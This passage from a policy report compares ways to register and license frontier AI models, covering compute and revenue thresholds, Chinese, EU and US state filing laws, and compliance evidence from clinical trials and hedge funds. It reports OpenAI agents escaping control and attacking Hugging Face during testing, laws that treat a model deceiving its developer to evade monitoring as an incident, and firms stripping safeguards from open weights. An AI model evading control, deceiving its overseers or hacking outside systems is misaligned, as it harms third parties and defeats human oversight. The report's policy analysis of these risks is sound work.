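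Capability is closest to what regulators care about. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether a capability-based rule applies to it, and a registry exists partly to tell officials which models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They want regulation to gather evidence before clearly dangerous properties appear, and a rule that applied only after someone had demonstrated the danger would come too late to do that.

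A capability score also depends on how much the tester spends on computing power. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes newer models that keep improving when users give them more computing power per task than they had in training. Such a model might score below the threshold when a regulator with a modest budget tests it, but perform well above it for a wealthy customer.

One possible compromise is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He wanted to slow development, but a registry could use the same measure. A company can avoid a compute threshold by training more efficiently, but it could not avoid a loss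 threshold this way, because better training lowers the loss. However, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

A threshold based on field of use works better for specialised models, such as the biological ones that have their own lower compute threshold in the 2024 design. A developer might avoid that lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text to the training data that it was no longer mainly biological. For general-purpose models, a threshold based on use would put much of the burden on customers, who decide how to use the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules can be at least as onerous as rules for developers, because the cost of complying discourages people from adopting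 AI at all.

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts. California reserves some duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Polk's *California governor signs transparency frontier artificial intelligence act*. The total includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its sales to a subsidiary. But the revenue test applies only to developers that have already trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that earned billions from models just under that threshold would have no duties under the law. A well-funded laboratory that had passed the threshold but sold nothing would be exempt from the duties reserved for large developers, even if its unreleased models were the most capable in the world.

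### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the developer, perhaps applying the rules to any company whose total annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passes a threshold. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, each at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a spending test should identify them without ranking their models. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office and now works at OpenAI.

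The case for regulating companies rests largely on where the risk comes from. Developers combine several models with other software and vary how much time they have to compute, and the result can be more dangerous than any one of the models. Other risks don't come from a model at all. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a rival might steal the secret of a more efficient training method. Rules that apply when a model is released do little about either, but a regulator responsible for the whole company could ask how it guards its secrets and who can alter its safety systems. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

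The approach would also have covered what a 10^26 threshold missed at Anthropic. The company's total spending would have made it subject to the rules, and officials could then have asked about every important model it had, regardless of training compute. The approach covers models in internal use too, because a company spends money on them whether or not it sells them.

The same evidence weakens the case for a spending test. If frontier models take less computing than outsiders believed, a smaller or more secretive company might build one without reaching the threshold, and a government could not rely on the company's accounts to find it. The commenters on LessWrong drew the same conclusion about how developers might escape international agreements that rely on monitoring chips. A conglomerate's measured spending also depends on how it classifies its work. If a search company improves its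 search engine with AI, its accountants could call the work research or routine maintenance.

Without model-level records, officials could not trace a problem to a particular model. Suppose a hospital reports that a model gave dangerous advice. If only companies are registered, officials would know to call Halvard Labs, but not which version the hospital used or whether other models derived from it share the fault. Customers could not check whether a particular model was registered. Suspending a company's registration would cut off all its models, even if only one was dangerous. People can also keep using downloaded models after the company that made them has closed.

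Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to keep model-level rules, but as a smaller part of a wider scheme for supervising the developer. For a registry, the sensible approach would be to decide who must file based on the company, then require an entry for each model it releases or relies on internally for important work. Small experimental models would be left out, as in the 2024 design.

SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, has a combined trigger of this kind. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was written by supporters of the bill who advised one of its sponsors. It says the bill would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model above 10^25. The bill's purpose is to limit how fast companies automate their research, but the same test could decide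 who has to file. It would exclude universities and small start-ups. It would also exclude a developer that trained such a model but spent less than $1 billion, because a company has to meet both conditions.

California officials have also considered much broader rules. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), on which Hadfield advised, include baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that includes a two-person company selling a chatbot built on someone else's model. A registry that broad would hold thousands of entries of little interest, and officials would still need a threshold to decide which ones to read.

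### Modified open-weight models

Suppose Tern's developer publishes its weights, and a small firm trains its own copy on another 100 million tokens to remove the safeguards. By the same rule of thumb, this takes

6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^20 operations,

or about one part in 400,000 of the initial training. If the law counts only the firm's own computing, the firm will never have to register. If the modified model inherits Tern's total, then above the threshold every student who adapts a copy for a class project becomes a frontier developer. A company-based rule does not help, because the small firm spends almost nothing.

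Lawmakers could require a new entry once the modifier's own training uses more than some share of the computing that went into the original. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the share at a third for deciding when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. For Tern, a third would be 3 × 10^25 operations, which hardly anyone adapting a downloaded model could afford. The rule would exempt both the students and the firm that removed the safeguards, since harmful changes can be among those that need the least training.

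A better test might be what the modifier has changed and how many people will use the result. A firm that offers a modified model to the public could file a short entry, naming the original and stating whether the safeguards are still in place. The duty could also fall on cloud companies that run modified models for customers. SB 1047 would have placed obligations on computing providers as well as developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, while California's current law covers only developers. Neither approach would cover someone running a copy on private machines. In those cases, officials will probably only ever have the original model's entry, which is a reason to make it thorough before the weights are released.

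The same question arises in a milder form for closed models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic and OpenAI both resume the initial training of existing models and sell the results under new names. If so, a registry entry would have to state whether a new product's count of training operations starts from zero or includes those used to train its predecessor.

### Registering agents

Agents make it even harder to define what the rules should cover. *Law at the Speed of AI* defines an agent as any system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. This includes agents that other agents create, copies that an agent makes of itself, and groups of agents working together. Under that definition, one customer request could produce hundreds of agents within minutes, and most would finish their work before an official could begin to review them.

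Training compute is of little use as a threshold for regulating agents. An agent running on a modest model with access to a company's bank account can lose more money than one running on a frontier model that can only search documents. The risk depends on what the agent has permission to do, which its operator can change quickly without training anything.

Werbach's tiers would at least match the paperwork to the agent. A temporary agent that searches documents could receive an identifier automatically, while an agent that can sign contracts would need the fuller record. But only the fuller record names a responsible person. Someone harmed by an agent in the basic tier could not use its identifier to find anyone to sue, unless the registrar had privately recorded who requested it. It would make more sense to require a responsible person in both tiers and let the other details vary.

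*Law at the Speed of AI* gives priority to identifying who is legally responsible for an agent. Existing technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but they can't establish this responsibility. The paper proposes registering each AI system as a legal object attached to an identified person or company, with terms that software checks as the agent acts. It also argues that organisations should deal only with registered agents, so that customers and trading partners would enforce registration, much as in the 2024 model registry.

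This would work best for agents that deal with strangers, for example to buy goods or negotiate a price, because the other side can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. It would work less well inside organisations. According to the paper, agents are already in use without approval in most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. A company cannot register agents it doesn't know it has. A registry built for commerce would also probably not have listed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were taking part in a test inside the company and had no business with anyone outside it.

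## What must developers already file, and has filing worked?

China, the European Union and a few American states require AI developers to file information with a government, or soon will. None of their rules creates the database that McKernon and colleagues designed, with a regularly updated entry for each family of models. China's filings describe services, and those starting in New York and Illinois in January 2027 will mostly describe companies. The EU requires developers to notify it about individual models, but a notification need not contain much.

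### China's two filing systems

China's filing rules began with the algorithms that recommend news, videos and products. Its *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations*, in force since March 2022, require a filing for any such service that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. A provider that refuses to correct a breach can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000).

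This is registration because the service is already running when the provider files, and under the provisions the regulator can reject a filing only if documents are missing.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require the same filing, plus a security assessment, for generative services that could influence public opinion. In practice, the regulator has turned the assessment into a separate procedure that a provider must complete before launch. A technical standard from February 2024 describes what a model must do to pass. The provider tests the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, mostly about politics and discrimination, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Officials also question the model themselves and can send it back for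 more work.

So the generative AI "filing" is really a licence. China's "registration" is a lighter procedure, open to businesses that build an app on a model that has already passed. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing and 105 had completed registration, according to the regulator.

The Chinese system already has something like the public look-up in the 2024 design. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have passed, and an app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so a customer can check. But the measures exempt companies that do not offer their services to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could use an unreleased model for its own research without filing anything. The 2024 design has the same gap. The tests also focus on what a chatbot will say, and officials learn much less from them about whether a model could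 break into computer systems or escape its developer's control.

### The EU's notifications and its database

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, or after the developer knows that it will, whichever comes first. Because companies plan their computing well in advance, a notification can be due before training has finished. McKernon and colleagues thought filing that early would produce unreliable entries. The EU largely avoids this problem by asking for little, chiefly evidence that the model meets the threshold. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

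The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk and keep it current, leaving out trade secrets. The notification duty has applied since August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce it from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, secure them and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act does not require them to hire an independent auditor.

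In Europe, developers already keep most of the information the 2024 registry would record in their own files. The Act requires them to document each model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and training compute, and, for the largest models, evaluation results. They must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission could assemble most of a model registry by requesting the documentation for every model on its list and asking for updates twice a year. Otherwise, an official who urgently needs information has to ask the company and wait.

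The EU's separate database of "high-risk" AI systems covers products for sensitive uses such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, rather than the models they run on. The provider must register a product before selling it, and public bodies must register their use of one. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section. If a software company built a hiring tool on Petrel 2, the invented model from Halvard Labs, it would have to register the tool but not Petrel 2. Entries have no field for the model a product runs on, so officials who learned of a fault in Petrel 2 could not search the database for the products it affects. Under the Act, these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses like these.

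### The American reporting duty of 2023

For a short time, the US federal government required companies to disclose more about their internal work than either European list does. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry. Any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them and how the model had done in safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second.

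The order covered models before release, and the hardware reports would have helped officials notice a developer that hadn't filed. It was in some ways a better source of information about frontier models than the 2024 registry, although it had no public look-up and nothing for customers to check. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule with quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The scheme had lasted less than fifteen months, and a new president could end it alone because Congress had never voted for it.

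### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since passed statutes, which are harder to undo. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Unlike the other two statutes, it requires a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

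The three laws use nearly the same definitions. New York and Illinois share California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue test for large developers. The rules cover a developer as soon as it starts training a model that meets the operations threshold. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce that risk.

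| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Statement identifying the developer | None | Every two years, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Every year, to the state emergency management agency |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to the same office | Every three months, to the same agency |
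| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Polk adds that New York's law, unlike California's, lets officials write further rules but does not protect whistleblowers.

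### A register of companies

The statement that identifies the developer is the part of these laws most like a registry. Both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* call it a "disclosure statement", although the developer files it with officials. A large developer must give its name and any trading names, the addresses of its headquarters and its offices in the state, and three people officials can contact. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, so most will probably have no owner to report.

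Neither state lets a large developer "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there without a current statement. Because the rule covers development, a large developer has to file while it is still training a model. The requirement resembles licensing, but neither law lets officials reject a complete statement because they think a model is dangerous.

Each state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Neither law requires the list to identify models. If Halvard Labs filed in New York, an official could learn from its statement whom to telephone at night. That is the first of the twelve rows in the invented entry for Petrel 2, and the statement would contain none of the others. Both laws require a new statement whenever "the frontier model" changes owner, even though the fields they list don't include the developer's models.

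Officials might be able to fix this without going back to the legislature. Under both laws, the statement must contain whatever information the office or agency requires, and New York's office may consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. If officials required the name, release date and training compute of each frontier model, the list of companies would become a basic model registry. A developer might object that this goes beyond what legislators intended, since they spelled out the fields in some detail.

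Both states divide the cost of running the scheme among the large developers, so the office doesn't have to compete with roads and schools for money. But if there are only five to ten such companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated, each will notice any increase in the office's budget and have a reason to resist it.

### Facts about each model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its own website before or when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

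These reports include evaluation results, the most useful part of a registry entry. They are also public, which the 2024 entries would not be. But the laws don't require a report to include the model's size, training compute, data, architecture or hardware, and without those figures nobody can run the arithmetic checks that would catch a careless lie. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that people can verify claims more easily. An official or a graduate student could assemble an unofficial registry of released frontier models in a weekend by taking the state's list of developers and collecting the reports from their websites.

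Even that registry would have large gaps, because a company on the list has to publish a report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below that threshold.

The quarterly summaries cover the risk from models that a developer uses internally, which the 2024 design leaves out. Large developers send the summaries to the state in confidence, and can propose a different schedule. They must summarise "any assessment" of this risk, so how much officials learn depends on how much assessing the company does. The company must explain how it assesses internal use in its framework, which it writes itself.

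### Incidents, audits and fines

The RAISE Act and the Illinois act define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk also counts. The definition includes one kind of early warning, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Developers must report this if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, as JD Supra notes.

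New York and Illinois exempt these reports, and the summaries of internal-use risk, from their freedom of information laws. The public will instead see anonymised totals in yearly reports that officials must produce, starting in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies file, the totals may have to be vague to keep people from guessing which company had an incident.

Illinois's audits will check whether a large developer has kept to its framework and met its publication duties. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and gets access to unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. But the audit covers only one section of the act. The rules on incident reports and on the statement identifying the developer are in other sections, so the auditor has no duty to check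 either filing. Legislators could extend the audit to both with little extra work for the auditor, who would already have the company's records and could use them to confirm who owns it and whether it failed to report an incident.

The fines are small relative to revenue. A developer that never files its statement, or won't correct a false one, owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. A fine of 4% of revenue, the data protection precedent that McKernon and colleagues cite, would be at least $20 million for the same company. The state attorney general could also seek the larger penalties in the table for failing to submit a required document, but only from large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but neither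 New York nor Illinois sets a penalty if it doesn't.

### California's first year

Of the three states, only California has any experience with its law so far. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, committing to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. OpenAI then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

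The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It had assessed the newer models under another policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI calls that framework the foundation of its approach and says the May document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project points out that the framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

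On the facts Forlini reports, the Midas Project has the better argument. A company can't satisfy a duty to follow its framework by following a different document. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers and kept them private, but the law also requires a summary of the assessments in the transparency report. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

The Midas Project could find this problem without an inspector because the framework and the reports on each model were public. It compared them and looked for what was missing. Under a confidential registry, only officials could have made that comparison, and they would have needed the time and interest to do so.

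The law is much weaker on the content of a framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the ..." A company that promises less therefore has fewer commitments it could violate. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the state laws necessary steps but likewise notes that they do not guarantee an adequate framework.

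California's dealings with OpenAI over its runaway agents also suggest that the required filings leave out a lot. In November 2026 the state sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, the attorney general still lacked the details even after issuing subpoenas. Few of the more than 80 cases would have counted as critical safety incidents if nobody was hurt.

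The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It argues in part that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested models under strict control. A company's assurances can therefore help a prosecutor, much as a false registry entry would, even where no filing rule applies.

### Whether the state laws will last

OpenAI has welcomed all three laws. Its article *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) says that states can create a national standard by copying one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that states have already done so, because the developers of advanced models operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

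Lehane wants other states to copy the published frameworks with their risk assessments, the incident reports and the independent audits. He doesn't mention the statement identifying the developer. He acknowledges that bills often pick up extra provisions to win votes, and warns against "policy creep". He may not have meant the statement, since it costs a company almost nothing to file. But a state that copied only what he lists would leave out the part that could most easily become a registry.

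Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, either draft could end the New York and Illinois filings before officials learn much from them.

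Illinois has planned for a federal law that doesn't fully override state law. A developer can comply with a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. New York allows this substitution only for incident reports, and developers must still send the state a copy of each one.

ARI would replace the scattered websites with a single federal catalogue. Developers would file their frameworks with a regulator, which would publish them all. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and report any material change within four business days. The catalogue would list only safety policies, though, so an official would still have to collect the facts about each model from elsewhere.

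### Filing duties in other fields

The AI filings are too new to show whether companies will file accurately and on time, but compliance with older filing requirements gives some idea. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them on a public website and to post the results within a year of finishing. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 36% had posted no results. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay, ten times the daily fine in New York and Illinois, but by then it had not fined anyone.

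These sponsors had all registered, but they failed to submit later information that took more work and might embarrass them. A model registry would probably have the same trouble with its half-yearly updates, and more with evaluation results than with names and addresses.

The study also gives some reason for optimism about AI filings. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. Frontier developers are mostly large companies with legal departments, and an official watching ten of them would notice a late filing sooner than one watching thousands. However, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre could count the missing results only because the register is public. Under the 2024 design, outsiders could see whether an entry existed but not whether the developer had kept it up to date.

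Some organisations file incomplete or inaccurate information because they don't know what they have. A 2020 executive order required American federal agencies to list their own uses of AI. *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (Government Accountability Office, 2023) found that 20 of the 23 agencies reviewed had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about each use. The other 15 lists had gaps or errors, and two included projects that the agencies later decided were not AI.

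The agencies struggled to decide what counted and to find it across large organisations, though they had no competitors to worry about. Guha and colleagues expect the number of filings and coordination between agencies to cause problems for AI registration. A frontier developer should find it easier to list its handful of large models, because each one costs so much to train. Listing every AI agent in use would be closer to what the federal agencies attempted, and would probably run into similar problems.

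Registration seems to have reduced misreporting by American hedge funds. The law at one time required many fund managers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, then dropped the requirement, and later restored it. In *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, Colleen Honigsberg (2019) used these changes to test for statistical signs of false reporting, such as suspiciously few small losses, and found that funds misreported their returns less under regulation. She attributes this to disclosure rules, which led managers to run their funds better, for instance by hiring an auditor or switching auditors.

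A model registry might work in a similar way. A developer that had to list its tests for biological risk might run some to avoid leaving the answer blank. But hedge funds were under pressure from investors, who could read the forms and take their money elsewhere, and from the commission, which could inspect any manager who registered. The 2024 registry would create neither pressure, because customers couldn't read the entries and the design leaves audits to later rules.

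American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins face much closer checks. McKernon and colleagues explain that the Federal Select Agent Program requires a laboratory to register which substances it holds, who has access to them and how it secures them. Inspectors then verify the filing, and the government runs background checks on key staff. An AI registry with similar powers could find out whether 40 people or 400 can copy Petrel 2's weights.

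## Should a government be able to refuse a release?

None of the three state laws lets officials stop a model they think is dangerous. A licensing law would.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was more cautious. Its 24 contributors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Their options for enforcing safety standards included a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, and licences for the release, and "potentially the development", of frontier models. They warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly to keep pace with AI.

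### From application to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full licensing scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. Suppose a fictional developer, Halvard Labs, wants to build Petrel 3, the successor to its Petrel 2, with more training compute than the scheme's threshold.

Halvard first applies for permission to train. In the application, it describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how capable the model will become as training proceeds. The regulator checks that Halvard has taken the agreed safety and security measures, and training can't begin until the regulator authorises it.

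While Petrel 3 trains under monitoring, the regulator writes a list of requirements for legal release, called a certification basis, and Halvard plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. One requirement might be that Petrel 3 gives a beginner no meaningful help with making a pathogen. Halvard could propose a trial comparing beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a search engine. Because the regulator and Halvard agree on the experiments before anyone has the results, Halvard can't leave out a test it expects to fail, which it could do in its registry entry.

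After training, Halvard runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them. If Petrel 3 meets every requirement, Halvard receives a deployment card that lists the conditions for legal release and gives instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. The conditions might restrict some functions to vetted customers, or forbid Halvard from publishing the weights. Anderljung and colleagues also expected many decisions to fall between unrestricted release and no release.

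If Petrel 3 fails, Halvard can add safeguards or retrain it and apply again, so a refusal would often only delay the release. Halvard would still need written reasons and a way to appeal. Otherwise officials could block a model indefinitely by never acting on the application.

Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information emerges after release. A licensing office could respond by tightening the licence's conditions or withdrawing the licence. If it withdrew the licence, Halvard would have to switch off Petrel 3 on its own servers. Like Hadfield's off-switch, this would accomplish little if Halvard had published the weights.

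### Permission to train or permission to release

Officials can examine a finished model before licensing its release, but when they license training they have only a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. *Certified Safe* therefore has officials check the training plan and the security around it, without demanding proof that the future model will be safe. It also suggests estimating capabilities at checkpoints during training. If Petrel 3 were as good at breaking into computers halfway through training as Halvard had predicted for the end, officials would have good reason to ask Halvard to pause and explain.

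The reason to start so early is that a trained model can do harm before anyone sells it, through theft or internal use. *Certified Safe* lists five main difficulties of licensing, the first of which is unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company. A release licence would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

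A training licence is more intrusive, though. Researchers would need permission to run a large experiment, and expensive chips might sit idle while they waited. It also depends more heavily on the compute threshold, since nobody can measure the capabilities of an untrained model. *Certified Safe* raises the concern that such a threshold would needlessly burden safe models. But Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's models suggest that, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, several frontier models would never have needed a licence.

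As with registration, lawmakers could also choose a point in between, when a company first trusts a model with privileged internal work. That point would be hard to define, since engineers routinely use partly trained models to check how training is going.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments let companies sell most products without prior approval and rely on lawsuits and recalls if something goes wrong. That works poorly when a recall is impossible. Once a model spreads, people can get around whatever safeguards its developer built, which Anderljung and colleagues call the proliferation problem. A pathogen made with a model's help would be even harder to recall. Lawsuits also work poorly when the damages, say a trillion dollars, exceed what the company can pay.

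A rough calculation shows where people part ways. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if its developer released it without review, *s* the chance that a review would catch the problem, and *H* the cost of the catastrophe. The expected benefit of the review is

*p* × *s* × *H*.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, and a review would catch half of all such problems. The expected benefit of the review is $50 million. Delaying a popular model by a month could easily cost its users and developer more than that. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the benefit is $5 billion, and the delay looks cheap. Nobody has good estimates of the probability or the harm for frontier models, so supporters and opponents of licensing can both do this calculation correctly and still disagree.

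The argument is strongest for open-weight models, since a developer can take a closed model offline within hours. But releasing a closed model may need a licence too, because switching it off doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Criminals who had used it for three days to find flaws in banking software, for example, would still know about those flaws.

*Certified Safe* also argues that licensing would improve companies' incentives. A company that releases first gets the revenue while everybody bears the risk, and competition pushes its rivals to skimp on safety too. If all of them need approval, a careful company loses less by testing thoroughly. Licensing also gives companies a reason to produce good evidence, because a vague application would keep Petrel 3 off the market, whereas Halvard could file a vague registry entry and keep selling it.

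Delaying a release can also reduce safety. When the government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model in June 2026, the company argued that keeping advanced tools from the people who defend computer systems left critical infrastructure more vulnerable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). A licensing office that considered only the harms from releasing models would refuse too many releases.

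### Missing standards, thin staffing and protected incumbents

Guha and colleagues doubt that governments could run such a scheme yet. Their first objection is that a licensing office must be able to define "safe enough", and nobody can do that for frontier models. Under the FAA, American commercial aviation has had two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year, according to *Certified Safe*. But the FAA can ask how much load a wing bears before it breaks, and engineers agree on how to measure that.

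*Certified Safe* largely concedes the point. Two of the five difficulties it identifies are writing a complete list of requirements that a company can show it meets, and designing experiments that reliably show this. Its most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluation techniques, begin specifying what makes a model ready for release, and get better at tracking compute. It disagrees with Guha and colleagues mainly about whether a government should build the licensing office while that work goes on. An office could begin with a few narrow prohibitions, such as on help with biological weapons, where testers have at least some idea what to measure. It would then have to counter the impression that a licensed model was safe in every other respect.

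In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell compared AI regulation with drug approval. They found that a simple copy of the FDA would suit AI poorly. The product is hard to define, some harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to, risks may spread from one place to another, and many parties share in building and using a model.

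The scheme in *Certified Safe* would have those problems too. A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but Halvard would keep adjusting Petrel 3, and its customers would connect it to tools that no experiment had included. The deployment card could require Halvard to return for approval after large changes, but it would do little to restrict a customer who combined Petrel 3 with another company's model. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, but they think governments could first learn from lighter rules and better testing.

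The second objection is that reviews would be hard to staff. Each one needs people who could earn far more at the companies they are reviewing, and the work comes in bursts because rivals tend to release in the same week. The total number of reviews would be manageable for a government. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are at most ten American companies at the frontier. If each released four models a year that needed review, officials would handle 40 reviews a year. On average, about three would be under way at once if each took 30 days (40 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3), and about ten if each took 90 days.

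An understaffed office would probably approve any application that looked plausible, because companies and their customers would complain loudly if it refused everything. That could be worse than having no licences, since the public would think the government had checked the models.

The third objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. A large developer can pay for a compliance department and lend its experts to the committees writing the standards. This is why Altman's support for licences in 2023 made some people suspicious. The effect should be modest if the threshold covers only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because applying for a licence would add little to that cost. It would be larger for a newcomer that reached the frontier on a small budget by using better algorithms.

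The power to refuse a release is also a serious matter for open-weight developers, who would have trouble promising that nobody would ever remove a safeguard. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on models themselves, as the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* They say restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers, while open models improve competition and cybersecurity. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

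### Testing without a veto

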